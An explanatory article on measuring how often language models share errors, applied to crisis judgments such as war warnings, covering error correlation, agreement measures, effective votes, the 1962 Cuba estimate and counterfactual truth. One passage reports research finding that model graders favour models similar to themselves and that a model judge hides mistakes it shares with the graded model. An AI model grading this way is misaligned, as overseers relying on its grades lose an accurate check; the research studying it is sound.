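# Defining and measuring shared error among language models on crisis judgments that never resolve

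## Crisis judgments and the measurement of shared error

A crisis judgment is an assessment or recommendation about an international crisis, such as what an adversary intends, how likely an attack is, or which response is best. Governments have long relied on human analysts for these judgments, and can now also ask large language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and answer questions in ordinary prose. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) lists predicting an adversary's moves as one possible use of such models. When two models are wrong about the same question, they share an error. Researchers have good ways to measure shared error on questions with known answers, but the right answer to most crisis judgments never becomes known.

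Suppose two rival states have both moved troops towards their common border. Each government asks a language model from a different company whether the other side is preparing to strike. Neither side is, but both models answer yes. Each government raises its alert level and sees the other do the same, which seems to confirm the warning. If only one model had been wrong, one side would have stayed calm, which would have been evidence against the other side's warning. Both models can also make the opposite mistake, so that neither government prepares for a war that is coming. Shared error also matters when a single government uses a second model to check the first, because the check helps only if the second model doesn't make the same mistakes.

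(Strictly, the two governments ask mirror-image questions. For scoring, one can treat the pair as a single item on which each model is right or wrong about its own half.)

### Error, bias, noise and disagreement

An error is a wrong answer to a particular question. Identifying one requires ground truth, which is an independently established correct answer. A question resolves when events or records settle its answer by criteria fixed beforehand. For example, "Will these forces cross the border before 1 June?" resolves, but many questions about intentions do not.

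Bias is a tendency to err in one direction over many questions. A model that answers "yes, they are preparing to strike" far too often has a bias towards alarm, although any single yes may be correct. Two models with this bias will share errors on questions where the alarming answer is false, but models can also share errors without having the same overall bias. Disagreement means that two models give different answers. Anyone can observe it without knowing the truth, and on a question with one right answer it shows that at least one model is wrong, though not which.

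Noise, the scatter in a model's answers when it is asked the same question repeatedly, is easier to fix than shared error. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), some fifteen small models made Fermi estimates, which are rough numerical guesses at quantities one cannot look up on the spot. Repeated answers from one model scattered almost independently around that model's average for the question, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.03. Different models, however, tended to miss in the same direction on the same questions, with correlations from 0.41 to 0.83 across four sets of results. Averaging thirty answers from one model therefore removes most of the noise but does not reduce the shared error.

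### From two error rates to a joint error rate

The following measures compare two models on the same set of resolved questions. A model's error rate p is the share of questions it answers wrongly, and the two models' rates are p₁ and p₂. The joint error rate q is the share that both answer wrongly. The agreement rate a is the share on which they give the same answer, right or wrong. The error correlation, phi, measures how much the two models' mistakes overlap beyond what their separate error rates predict.

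The link between these quantities takes a few lines to derive. Give each model a score of 1 on every question it gets wrong and 0 on every question it gets right. The average of the first model's scores is p₁ and their variance is p₁(1 − p₁), and likewise for the second. The product of the two scores is 1 only where both models are wrong, so the average product is q. The covariance of two sets of scores is the average product minus the product of the averages, here q − p₁p₂. Phi is the ordinary correlation coefficient, the covariance divided by the two standard deviations:

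phi = (q − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

Rearranging gives the joint error rate:

q = p₁p₂ + phi × √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

The term p₁p₂ is what the joint error rate would be if the two models' mistakes were unrelated. The rest is the amount by which the actual joint error rate is above that, or below it if phi is negative.

The error rates alone also set limits on q. Two models cannot both be wrong more often than the better of them is wrong. And if the two error rates add up to more than 1, some of the mistakes have to overlap. So

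max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ q ≤ min(p₁, p₂)

*The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) proves the same pair of limits for joint correctness, the share of questions that a model and a compressed copy of it both get right.

Suppose models A and B each answer 100 yes/no questions that have since resolved. A is wrong on 25, B is wrong on 30, and both are wrong on 20.

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
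| A right | 65 | 10 | 75 |
| A wrong | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Here p₁ = 0.25, p₂ = 0.30 and q = 0.20. Two wrong answers to a yes/no question are always the same, so the models agree on the 65 questions both get right and the 20 both get wrong, and a = 0.85. (In general, a = 1 − p₁ − p₂ + 2q for yes/no questions.) If the mistakes were unrelated, both models would be wrong on 7.5% of questions. Dividing the surplus, 0.20 − 0.075 = 0.125, by the product of the two standard deviations, about 0.198, gives a phi of about 0.63. B is wrong 30% of the time overall but 80% of the time when A is wrong, so it is not much use as a check on A.

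With these error rates, q can be at most 0.25, which would make phi 0.88. Phi can reach 1 only when the two error rates are equal, so a low phi between a strong model and a weak one may reflect only their difference in accuracy.

The same phi increases shared error by a larger factor when models are more accurate. If both models have an error rate of 2% and phi stays at 0.63, the formula predicts that both will be wrong on about 1.3% of questions, roughly 32 times the 0.04% expected if their errors were independent. In the 100-question example, the factor was under three. A government that trusts two models because each is rarely wrong would be treating their errors as independent, and so would underestimate shared error by a larger factor than if the models were less accurate.

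One hundred questions give only a rough estimate. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) found that the 95% confidence interval for a measure closely related to phi is still about 0.2 wide with 400 questions. In the example above, that measure is 0.625, and a standard approximation gives a range of about 0.45 to 0.80. The paper also offers a way to interpret these values. When two models have equal error rates, a correlation of 0.6 is what one would see if the second model copied the first on 60% of questions and answered independently on the rest. This is a statistical equivalence and does not imply that either model copied the other.

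### Wrong together, and wrong in the same way

Phi depends only on whether each model is right or wrong. That is enough when a question has two options, but a question such as "which of these four responses is best?" has three wrong answers, so two models can both be wrong but give different advice. Suppose the 100 questions had four options each, and the models picked the same wrong option on 12 of the 20 joint failures. Phi would still be 0.63, but the agreement rate would drop to 0.77. The same-wrong-option rate, which is the share of joint failures where both models pick the same wrong option, would be 60%.

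*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses this rate as its main measure. It draws on existing answers from two public leaderboards, Stanford's HELM (71 models, 14,042 multiple-choice questions) and one run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models (349 models, 12,032 questions). Each HELM question has three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would match a third of the time. The average pair matched 60% of the time. Most questions on the Hugging Face leaderboard have ten options, and the chance rate there is 12.7%, but the average pair matched 42% of the time. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM exceeded the chance rate.

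For a third dataset, the researchers had 20 models rate how well résumés fit job descriptions across 1,800 pairings, and compared the models' ratings with human ratings on a hand-labelled subset. This task is closer to a crisis judgment than a multiple-choice exam is, because fit is partly a matter of opinion, as the researchers acknowledge. For models of average accuracy from different companies, the models' deviations from the human ratings correlated with each other at about 0.65.

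Their regressions are directly relevant to the two governments in the opening case. A shared developer raised the same-wrong-option rate by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on HELM, and a shared base architecture raised it by 7.6 on Hugging Face. These are modest additions to a rate that was already high between unrelated models. On HELM, a one-standard-deviation increase in either model's accuracy was associated with a further increase of about 5.5 points. Some of the overlap could not have been predicted from company names. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both missed, which made up about 22% of all questions, and the researchers knew of no public link between the two models.

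The same-wrong-option rate is calculated only over joint failures, so it doesn't measure how common they are. Two models could choose the same wrong option in nearly all their joint failures and yet have almost none. Kim and colleagues point out another weakness, which is that the measure treats all wrong answers alike, even though some are closer to the truth and better models may choose them for that reason.

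### Correcting for accuracy

Raw agreement is a poor guide to similarity because good models agree by being right. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann dealt with this in *Beyond accuracy* (2020), a comparison of image-recognition systems with people. Their measure, error consistency, starts from the share of questions on which both are right or both are wrong, subtracts the share that unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach, and divides by the largest excess possible:

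error consistency = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

In the yes/no example, the observed share is 0.85 and the expected share is 0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.60, which gives (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.625. This is nearly the same as phi, and the two are identical when the error rates are equal.

Error consistency counts two different wrong answers as a match, however, so two models that are always wrong in different ways get a perfect score. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a replacement that they call CAPA, for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement. It keeps the formula and changes both ingredients. Observed agreement becomes the chance that the two models would pick the same option if one drew an answer from each according to the probabilities it gives the options. Two models that split 51 to 49 and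 49 to 51 on a question then count as nearly alike, whereas a comparison of their top answers would count them as opposed. Expected agreement becomes

c₁c₂ + (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂) × 1/(k − 1)

where c₁ and c₂ are the average probabilities the two models give to the correct option and k is the number of options (if k varies, one averages the last factor over the questions). Where only the chosen answers are available, c is simply accuracy, and on yes/no questions CAPA then reduces to error consistency. In the four-option version of the example, observed agreement is 0.77, expected agreement is 0.525 + 0.075/3 = 0.55, and CAPA comes to 0.49.

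Goel and colleagues used this measure to compare 130 models from a public leaderboard. They sorted the models into five bands by accuracy and computed each model's average CAPA with models from other developers in its own band. More accurate models had higher CAPA on both question sets. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty did not seem to explain the trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. They also had nine models grade other models' free-text answers without an answer key. The graders gave higher grades to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge inflates the scores of models weaker than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. Using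 one model's answers as the key for another therefore hides the errors they share.

### Tempting wrong answers

The factor 1/(k − 1) in CAPA is based on the assumption that unrelated models spread their wrong answers evenly over the wrong options. But some questions have one wrong answer that is much more plausible than the others. For example, troop movements for an exercise can look like the start of an invasion. Models that get such a question wrong will tend to choose the same wrong answer, even if they have little else in common.

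How much this matters depends heavily on the material. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. But in *Mind's Eye* (2026), on two visual puzzle tasks that included wrong options designed to look right, the models' errors were spread about evenly over all the wrong options.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how often wrong answers coincide instead of assuming that they are spread evenly across the incorrect options. They had 38 models answer questions from ten benchmarks five times each. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how often two wrong answers to a given question coincide, and used that rate in place of CAPA's 1/(k − 1). The measured rate between different models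 was up to 3.2 times the even-spread figure. CAPA therefore gave higher scores than their measure, although the two ranked pairs of models in almost the same order. This suggests that accounting for especially tempting wrong answers matters more for estimating how much error models share than for identifying which pairs share the most.

Their version also separates two quantities that a single score combines. Among questions that at least one model gets wrong, the rate at which both give the same wrong answer is the product of joint failure (the chance that both are wrong, given that at least one is) and error agreement (the chance that the wrong answers match, given that both are wrong). In the four-option example, joint failure is 20/35, error agreement is 12/20, and the product is 12/35, or about 0.34. If wrong answers matched by chance a third of the time, the corrected score would be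 0.31. If other models' wrong answers also matched 60% of the time on these questions, this pair's error agreement would be ordinary, but the corrected score would fall only to 0.27. The remaining 0.27 comes from the two models failing on the same questions. Some of that overlap may occur because certain questions are harder for both models, since the calculation assumes that a model's error rate is the same on every question.

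The correction helps establish whether two models resemble each other more than any two models would. For the rival governments, though, the most dangerous case is a misleading signal that leads every model to a wrong answer, and the correction would subtract that case as "chance." The relevant measures of their risk are the uncorrected q and the share of it in which the wrong answers match.

Even recent models share more wrong answers than expected by chance under the stricter correction. Tieman and Markou tested 38 models, including versions of GPT-5.6, and sorted pairs into fifths by how similar the two models' open-ended prose was in structure. The average corrected score was 0.17 in the most similar fifth and 0.09 in the least similar. A score of zero would have meant no excess over chance.

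### How many independent opinions a panel contains

Phi describes a pair. For a larger group one can convert the average phi into a number of effective votes, the number of fully independent judges that would carry as much information as the group does. The average of k equally correlated error scores has a variance (1 + (k − 1) × phi)/k times that of a single score, and the average of n independent ones has 1/n. Setting the two equal gives

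effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average phi)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this to nine models from seven families, where models in a family share a developer or a base model. For 1,000 items, the models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. 100 people had already labelled each item, and the majority label served as the correct answer. Phi ranged from 0.16 to 0.60 over the 36 pairs of models and averaged 0.391, so the nine models amounted to 2.18 effective votes (95% interval 2.07 to 2.31). At that average phi, adding more models could not raise the total above about 2.6.

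The nine-model panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. In a simulation where the models kept their individual error patterns but voted independently, the majority was right on about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. They all gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them, or about 9%.

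The models were marked against a human majority on sentences that people read in different ways, so some of their "errors" may be defensible readings. Two of Kohli's results count against this as the main explanation. On the 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, effective votes rose only to 2.67. On a separate task with fixed correct answers, choosing the better of two responses, the figure was 1.99. Differences in difficulty, measured by how much the annotators disagreed, explained 6.8% of the gap between actual and independent voting, or 13.5% with a finer grading. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered effective votes slightly, to 1.94.

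A panel with a low count can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026) applied the same formula to 21 judge configurations that checked product data and found about 2.6 effective votes, yet the panel beat every one of its members. In the Colombian law benchmark, however, a vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions.

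The evidence on model families is also mixed. *SynthAVE* reports an average phi of 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. In the nine-judge study, the difference was only about 0.05, and the highest phi, 0.603, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, models from rival companies. Each was wrong on about 32% of items. The formula for q then gives a joint error rate of about 23%, compared with 10% if their errors were unrelated. On this evidence, two governments that buy from different developers get some protection from shared error, but much less than they would if the models' errors were unrelated.

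### Which quantities need ground truth

All of these results depend on an answer key, and mistakes in the key can create the appearance of shared error. When the key is wrong, every model that answers correctly is marked wrong on the same question. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* reports an audit that flagged 5.5% of items as possibly mislabelled. Removing them changed the models' average error per item by 5.3%, so bad labels were not the main source of shared error in that study. Such an audit is possible only where someone can look up the answers.

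| Quantity | Does it need ground truth? |
|---|---|
| Agreement rate (a) and disagreement | No |
| Noise in one model's repeated answers | No |
| Bias | Yes, though the true overall frequency of each answer can be enough |
| Error rate (p) | Yes |
| Joint error rate (q) | Yes |
| Error correlation (phi) | Yes |
| Same-wrong-option rate | Yes |
| CAPA | Not for observed agreement, but yes for the chance term, which uses accuracy |
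| Score corrected for tempting wrong answers | Yes |
| Effective votes | Yes, because the formula uses phi |

When crisis judgments never resolve, *a* is the only measure of two models' overlap that anyone can compute directly. A high value of *a* is consistent with the models being right together or wrong together.

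## What it means for a crisis judgment to be wrong

Error rates and error correlations presuppose that each question has a correct answer. Some crisis judgments have one that the adversary is hiding, but it is doubtful that others have one at all. An analyst can also be wrong in more than one sense, by giving a false answer that was the most sensible reading of the evidence or a true answer for bad reasons.

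### Four kinds of judgment

| Kind | Example | Is there a true answer? | Can anyone learn it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden fact | "Their leader has ordered an attack" | Yes | Yes. Insiders know it already, and outsiders sometimes find out later |
| Probability of a single event | "The chance of an attack this month is 20%" | Disputed, though there is a true answer about whether the attack happens | The event, yes. The probability, no |
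| Counterfactual | "Restraint would have prevented the war" | Disputed | Not by observation, though evidence can rule some answers out |
| Recommendation | "A blockade is the best response" | Only relative to a set of values, and only if the counterfactuals behind it have answers | No, though evidence can show that some options are bad |

The simplest crisis judgments are about hidden facts. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA office that drafted national intelligence estimates, gave the Soviet Bison bomber as an example in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964). American analysts had photographed the plane, listened to it and timed it in flight, but they could only estimate how many there were, while some Soviet official knew exactly. Facts like this may come out later through defectors, archives or better photographs, but some never do. Kent pointed out that nobody could give even the population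 of Yemen.

A leader's present intention, if there is one, is a hidden fact. Later behaviour is imperfect evidence of it, because the other side may deter an attack that the leader had planned.

A single event can prove a probability forecast wrong only if the forecast was 0% or 100%. If a model puts the chance of an attack at 20%, neither an attack nor a quiet month contradicts it. Whether a true probability exists depends on what "probability" means. Philosophers distinguish credence, a degree of belief, from objective chance, a feature of the world (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Counterfactuals*, 2019). A credence of 20% can be more or less reasonable, but there is no correct figure for it to match. If the 20% is a claim about chance, a correct figure exists, but one event cannot reveal it. Over many forecasts, one can check whether events rated at 20% happen about a fifth of the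 time, but this tests the forecaster rather than any single forecast.

### When the leader has not decided

Kent distinguished hidden facts from matters that nobody has yet decided. One of his examples was the Soviet stance in Cuba the following year. Soviet leaders might have put the question off, or settled it and then changed their minds. He compared this to asking people about next year's holiday, writing down the answer, and asking again a year later.

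If a leader is undecided about attacking, an answer key that offers only "plans to attack" and "plans to keep the peace" has no correct option, so two models that agree on either answer are both wrong. If the leader later attacks and someone fills in the key from that outcome, models that answered "plans to attack" get credit for detecting a plan that did not exist at the time. A better question is whether the leader has decided to attack as of a given date, because "no" is then correct even if the attack comes later. A false warning may also help cause an attack, if it puts the other side on alert and the undecided leader decides to attack in response.

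### Three standards of error

There are at least three things people can mean when they call a judgment wrong:

- **The truth standard:** what the judgment asserts is false.
- **The evidence standard:** the judgment was unreasonable on the evidence then available.
- **The results standard:** acting on the judgment led to a worse result than an available alternative would have.

A crisis judgment can be false, poorly reasoned or harmful in its results, and it can fail in one of these ways without failing in the others. Suppose a model predicts an attack because of an intercepted order that looks genuine but that the other side planted. The prediction is false but reasonable. Another model might dismiss a genuine stand-down order, predict peace because "that country never attacks in winter", and turn out to be right. An answer key would count this prediction as correct despite the poor reasoning.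 A warning can also be true and well supported, yet lead a government to mobilise in a way that turns a small attack into a large war. If staying calm would have kept the attack small, the warning fails only in its results.

The truth standard works best for judgments about hidden facts. The evidence standard is the main one for single-event probabilities, because one event can't show that a probability was false. Calling a recommendation false usually means that something else would have turned out better, which is the results standard. The evidence standard applies to all four kinds of judgment, but someone has to decide what was reasonable, which in practice usually means asking experts.

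### The September 1962 estimate

In the summer of 1962 the Soviet Union was shipping growing quantities of arms to Cuba. On 19 September the heads of the US intelligence agencies approved Special National Intelligence Estimate 85-3-62, *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962). It concluded that the main purpose of the shipments was to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attempt to overthrow it. It acknowledged that Moscow would gain a considerable military advantage from installing medium- and intermediate-range nuclear missiles in Cuba, but judged this out of line with Soviet practice and policy, and rated a submarine base as more likely. *Telegram 77871 from McCone, September 18* called the missile deployment "unlikely" because of the risk of American intervention.

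On 14 October an American spy plane photographed the missile sites. Kent conceded that "we came down on the wrong side." Lehman (1962), in *CIA Handling of the Soviet Build-up in Cuba*, reasoned that Moscow must have made its decision by the spring, so in September there was already a fact to get right. "Unlikely" is a probability, and one unlikely event doesn't refute it. But the drafters' underlying belief that Soviet policy excluded missiles in Cuba was false, because the policy had already changed.

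Kent argued that the estimate was reasonable on the evidence. American agencies had no direct evidence of a decision to send missiles. Human observers had sent in more than a thousand reports in the six months before 14 October, and the CIA's inspector general later picked out eight that could relate to offensive weapons. Kent thought that at most two or three of these should have made analysts stop and reconsider, and none of those had arrived by 19 September. Aerial photographs had also repeatedly shown ground observers to be mistaken, which gave analysts reason to discount such reports. They therefore relied on precedent. Soviet leaders had been cautious in earlier Cold War crises, and Moscow must have known how furious Americans were about Castro, so putting missiles in Cuba looked like a reckless gamble.

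Kent also rejected two obvious ways of playing safe. An estimate that only lists what the Soviets might do is of little use to someone who has to plan, and one that always assumes the worst leads its readers to stop listening or do something drastic.

Michael Douglas Smith answered this defence in *The Perils of Analysis* (2007). He thought the weakest part of the analysis was its premise that Moscow understood how Americans felt, which nobody seems to have checked. The analysts had in effect imagined a Soviet leader who thought like a Western politician and was alert to American public opinion. Nikita Khrushchev had in fact calculated that the United States would not dare to act once the missiles were operational. John McCone, the director of the CIA, had expected missiles since at least 10 August and said so.

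McCone's being right does not show that the evidence favoured his view. But the complaint about the unchecked premise doesn't depend on the outcome, because the drafters could have stated the premise in September and warned readers how much the estimate depended on it. The judgment "unlikely" seems defensible on the evidence they had. Their confidence is harder to defend, especially as Kent recalled the original wording as "highly unlikely". Kent also argued that the firm American reaction gave the estimate a kind of validation after the fact. The reaction did confirm the analysts' view of how Washington would respond, but they had misjudged what response Khrushchev expected.

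The estimate can't be judged by the results standard, because nobody knows what a different estimate would have led to. Kent doubted that a revised estimate in early October would have pushed the government into urgent action, and officials were already receiving the new reports through other channels. A warning in September might have led to earlier flights and a calmer crisis, or to an air strike.

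Two models given only the September file could both have answered "unlikely" for the same good reasons. That would be a shared error by the truth standard but not by the evidence standard. The choice of standard can greatly change the measured joint error rate. In the earlier 100-question example, both models were wrong on 20 questions. If the evidence strongly supported the wrong answer on 15 of those, the joint error rate by the evidence standard drops from 20% to 5%, plus any questions that both models got right through bad reasoning. All 20 shared errors endanger rival governments, so the truth standard measures their risk. The evidence standard helps show how much of that risk better reasoning could remove.

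Two models that give opposite answers about a hidden fact may both meet the evidence standard, because ambiguous evidence can support either answer.

### Outcome bias

People who apply the evidence standard afterwards usually know the outcome. An introduction to *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates*, CIA's collection of Kent's essays, ranks the 1962 estimate among the "greatest estimative blunders" in the history of American intelligence. It is hard to tell how much of that verdict is based on the estimate's reasoning and how much on the later discovery of the missiles.

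Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, showed that people rate a decision differently depending on how it turned out, even when the outcome has no bearing on the decision's quality. They call this outcome bias. In their first experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decided to operate on a man with heart trouble. The operation would relieve the man's pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but it kills 8% of patients. The average rating of the decision was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the odds were identical. Over seven such pairs of cases, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher after a success.

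Each student had rated both versions, and many remembered their earlier answers and repeated them, which probably shrank the effect. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. The gap between ratings after success and after failure was 0.77 to 1.10 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 in the original. Even people who said outcomes should not count showed a gap of 0.64, though with a wide margin of error (0.21 to 1.08).

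Outcome bias differs from hindsight bias, in which people who know the outcome overestimate how predictable it was. Baron and Hershey ruled out hindsight bias by telling participants the odds. In a real crisis nobody states the odds, so both biases can operate at once.

Outcomes are sometimes relevant, though. An evaluator who doesn't know what the decision-maker knew can infer some of it from the result, and the results of a series of similar decisions can reveal the true odds. Baron and Hershey add that outcomes are most useful as evidence when decision-makers have reasons to mislead their evaluators about what they knew.

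Hindsight is easier to keep out of the assessment when a language model made the judgment, because researchers can save the exact file the model received and show it to raters who don't know what happened next. Famous crises work poorly for this, since the raters know the outcome and the model may have learned it in training.

### Why nobody can observe the best response

Recommendations raise further problems, and it helps to take the argument one premise at a time.

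1. A response is the best one if it would lead to a better result than every other response available.
2. A government can take only one course of action, counting any combination of measures as a single course. If it blockades a port, nobody sees what an air strike or a private protest would have led to.
3. Nobody can rerun the crisis. The next one will have different leaders and weapons, and the people in it will remember this one.
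4. Even the course taken reveals only one of the results it might have had. Peace after a blockade may have been luck.
5. Results differ in kind. They include deaths, territory, the trust of allies and the risk of a later war, so to rank them one has to decide how much each matters.
6. People weigh these things differently, and no observation shows whose weights are correct.

Premises 5 and 6 would apply even to someone who knew every consequence, so a complete record of the crisis would still not show which response was best. Suppose that standing firm keeps a disputed island but carries a 5% risk of a war that would kill 10,000 people, while giving way loses the island and carries no risk. The expected death toll from standing firm is then 500, but no fact about the crisis determines whether the island is worth that many lives.

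When two models both recommend standing firm, they may share values rather than a mistake. Some recommendations are still plainly wrong. A response that is worse than another on every count is a bad choice however those counts are weighed, and a recommendation to bomb a missile site rests on a false premise if the site is empty. Every response can be played out from the same starting point in a simulation, but the simulated outcomes may differ from those of a real crisis.

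### Do counterfactuals have truth values?

The argument so far depends on the assumption that untried responses have real but unseen results, and philosophers disagree about whether they do. The most popular account of claims about what would have happened comes from Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, who developed it separately in the late 1960s and early 1970s. It uses possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have been. On this account, "If A had happened, C would have happened" is true when C holds in the closest worlds where A happens, meaning those that differ least from the actual one.

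Lewis's and Stalnaker's theories disagree when several worlds are equally close. Shaffer (2016) discusses an example from W. V. O. Quine in *What if Bizet and Verdi Had Been Compatriots?* If the French composer Bizet and the Italian composer Verdi had been compatriots, we could say that Bizet would have been Italian or that Verdi would have been French, and each requires a change of the same size. Lewis allows ties, so he counts both statements as false because neither holds in all the closest worlds. Stalnaker allows only one closest world, and where nothing determines which world that is, he calls both statements indeterminate, meaning neither true nor false.

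Whether two models share an error can depend on whether we use Lewis's or Stalnaker's account. Suppose one model answers "with restraint, there would have been peace", another answers "with restraint, there would still have been war", and the closest worlds include some with peace and some with war. On Lewis's account both models are wrong even though they disagree, which violates the assumption in the formulas for yes/no questions that two wrong answers always match. On Stalnaker's account neither model is wrong, so there is no error to share. According to its abstract, *Bivalence and subjunctive conditionals* sides with Lewis and defends the principle that every such statement is either true or false. The defence depends on distinguishing two kinds of denial. "It is not so that restraint would have brought peace" is a weaker claim than "restraint would have led to war", so a question for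 a model has to make clear which of the two a "no" would mean.

Philosophers also disagree about what makes one world closer than another. In Kit Fine's example, President Nixon has a button that launches nuclear missiles at Russia, but he never presses it. It seems true that if he had pressed it, there would have been a nuclear war. But a world where he presses it and a short circuit stops the launch resembles the actual world far more than a world in ruins does, so a simple test of resemblance gives the wrong answer. Lewis replied with a ranking in which breaches of natural law and exact match with actual history matter a great deal, and rough resemblance afterwards matters little or not at all. The short circuit requires an extra small breach of natural law, so the world with the war is closer under this ranking. Critics have found counterexamples to the ranking as well, according to the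 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

Context matters too. In another of Quine's examples, Caesar commands in the Korean War. One can say that he would have used the atom bomb, if the conversation is about his ruthlessness, or catapults, if it is about his weapons. Similarly, "restraint" in a crisis might mean sending a secret letter or not replying at all.

Alan Hájek argues that most ordinary counterfactuals are false, because there is nearly always some small chance that things would have gone otherwise. If he is right, almost every unqualified statement about what restraint would have achieved is false, and models that make such statements constantly share errors. A more cautious wording, such as "restraint would have made war less likely", avoids this objection but is just as hard to check.

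Shaffer points out that making Bizet Dutch would require more extensive changes than making him Italian, so one can reject that answer without settling the tie between the other two. (He thinks the tie reflects what our beliefs can support, and sees no need for statements that are neither true nor false.) Historians can likewise reject the claim that the drafters of the September 1962 estimate would have found strong evidence of missiles if they had read their files more carefully, because Kent's chronology shows that the telling reports had not yet arrived. The claim that Washington would have acted in September if the estimate had called missiles likely remains open. Two models that both give an answer the record rules out share an error on either Lewis's or Stalnaker's account, so a partial answer key is possible even for counterfactuals.

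### Contested ground truth in foreign policy

Pozniak and Sania (2026) argue in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* that these difficulties are built into foreign policy. States keep some of their preferences private and deliberately misrepresent them, so adversaries are trying to keep the ground truth from analysts. No one can observe what would have happened if a government had chosen differently. Governments also pursue security, legitimacy, economic advantage and political survival at home at once, which makes defining success "partly a political act". The consequences of a decision may take years to appear, and by then they are hard to trace to any one choice.

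One literature search looked for tests of AI systems under these conditions in 79,954 records dated from 2018 to April 2026. The search matched keywords in titles and abstracts, used a language model (GPT-5.5) to sort 1,370 of the records, and included a manual check of the closest matches. Twelve papers remained, or about 0.015%. Five evaluate AI on real-world statecraft, including war games and territorial disputes. The other seven use stand-ins, mostly the board game Diplomacy, where fixed rules determine who wins. A wider group of 413 papers covers neighbouring subjects such as cyber operations and general negotiation.

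The screen seems to have missed little in its own collection. It found all 17 papers the researchers had chosen beforehand as a check, and a sample of 500 records that the keywords had excluded contained no other paper that met the strict criteria. But it covered only the titles and abstracts of public work, and Pozniak and Sania acknowledge that governments may have their own classified evaluations.

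Pozniak and Sania warn that systems across ministries and allied states could fail together because they share suppliers and model families. They add that classified purchases make it hard to tell how much governments already depend on the same few systems. For testing, they propose breaking foreign-policy work into small tasks, such as checking whether a model cites its evidence accurately. For each task, evaluators would state in advance what they can score directly, what experts must judge, and what the test must leave unresolved.

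## Agreement between models when the truth is unknown

Researchers can compare two models' answers even without an answer key. But high agreement alone does not show that the models are right or that they share errors.

### What an agreement rate leaves open

Two models agree on a yes/no question when both are right or both are wrong. Adding their error rates counts the joint errors twice, so at least one model is wrong on p₁ + p₂ − q of the questions, and both are right on the remaining 1 − p₁ − p₂ + q. Adding the share on which both are wrong gives the agreement rate:

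a = 1 − p₁ − p₂ + 2q

Suppose two models agree 90% of the time and, for simplicity, have equal error rates. All of these cases fit:

| Error rate of each model (p) | Joint error rate (q) | Phi |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | −0.05 |
| 10% | 5% | 0.44 |
| 30% | 25% | 0.76 |
| 50% | 45% | 0.80 |
| 70% | 65% | 0.76 |
| 90% | 85% | 0.44 |
| 95% | 90% | −0.05 |

In the first row, two accurate models never make the same mistake. In the third row, each model is wrong on 30% of questions, and on 25% of questions both are wrong. A government that sees only the models' answers can't tell which pair it has.

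Exactly one model is wrong on each disagreement, so the two error rates must add up to at least 10% and cannot differ by more than 10 percentage points. The joint error rate can still be anywhere from 0% to 90%.

The table has the same phi values from the bottom up as from the top down. This is because swapping true and false on every question in an answer key leaves the models' answers unchanged but makes every right answer wrong and every wrong answer right, so joint correctness becomes joint error and each p becomes 1 − p. For the same reason, Platanios, Poon and colleagues needed an extra assumption in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*. Replacing every error rate with one minus itself would fit their data equally well.

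Swapping every answer in the key leaves phi unchanged because it reverses both models' scores, but swapping only some answers can change phi. If two models agree on 90 of 100 questions, a key could make both wrong on none of the 90, on 25 of them or on all of them, and the models' answers fit each key equally well. Assuming that both models beat chance rules out the bottom half of the table, but q can still be anything up to 45%.

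Adding more models does not solve the problem. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) examines a simpler quantity than shared error, the share of questions whose true answer is yes. If the models' errors may depend on each other in any way, that share could be anything from 0% to 100%, however many models answer and however often. This holds even if we assume that questions with a true yes attract at least as many yes answers as the others, because the data always fit the possibility that the answers are unrelated to the truth. A valid 95% confidence interval would therefore have to cover the whole range at least 90% of the time.

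Outside information can narrow the range. Suppose past cases show that when both models warn of an attack, one follows at least 80% of the time. If both models warn of an attack on 30% of a new set of questions, and the 80% minimum still holds, then at least 24% of the new questions involve real attacks and at most 6% are shared false alarms.

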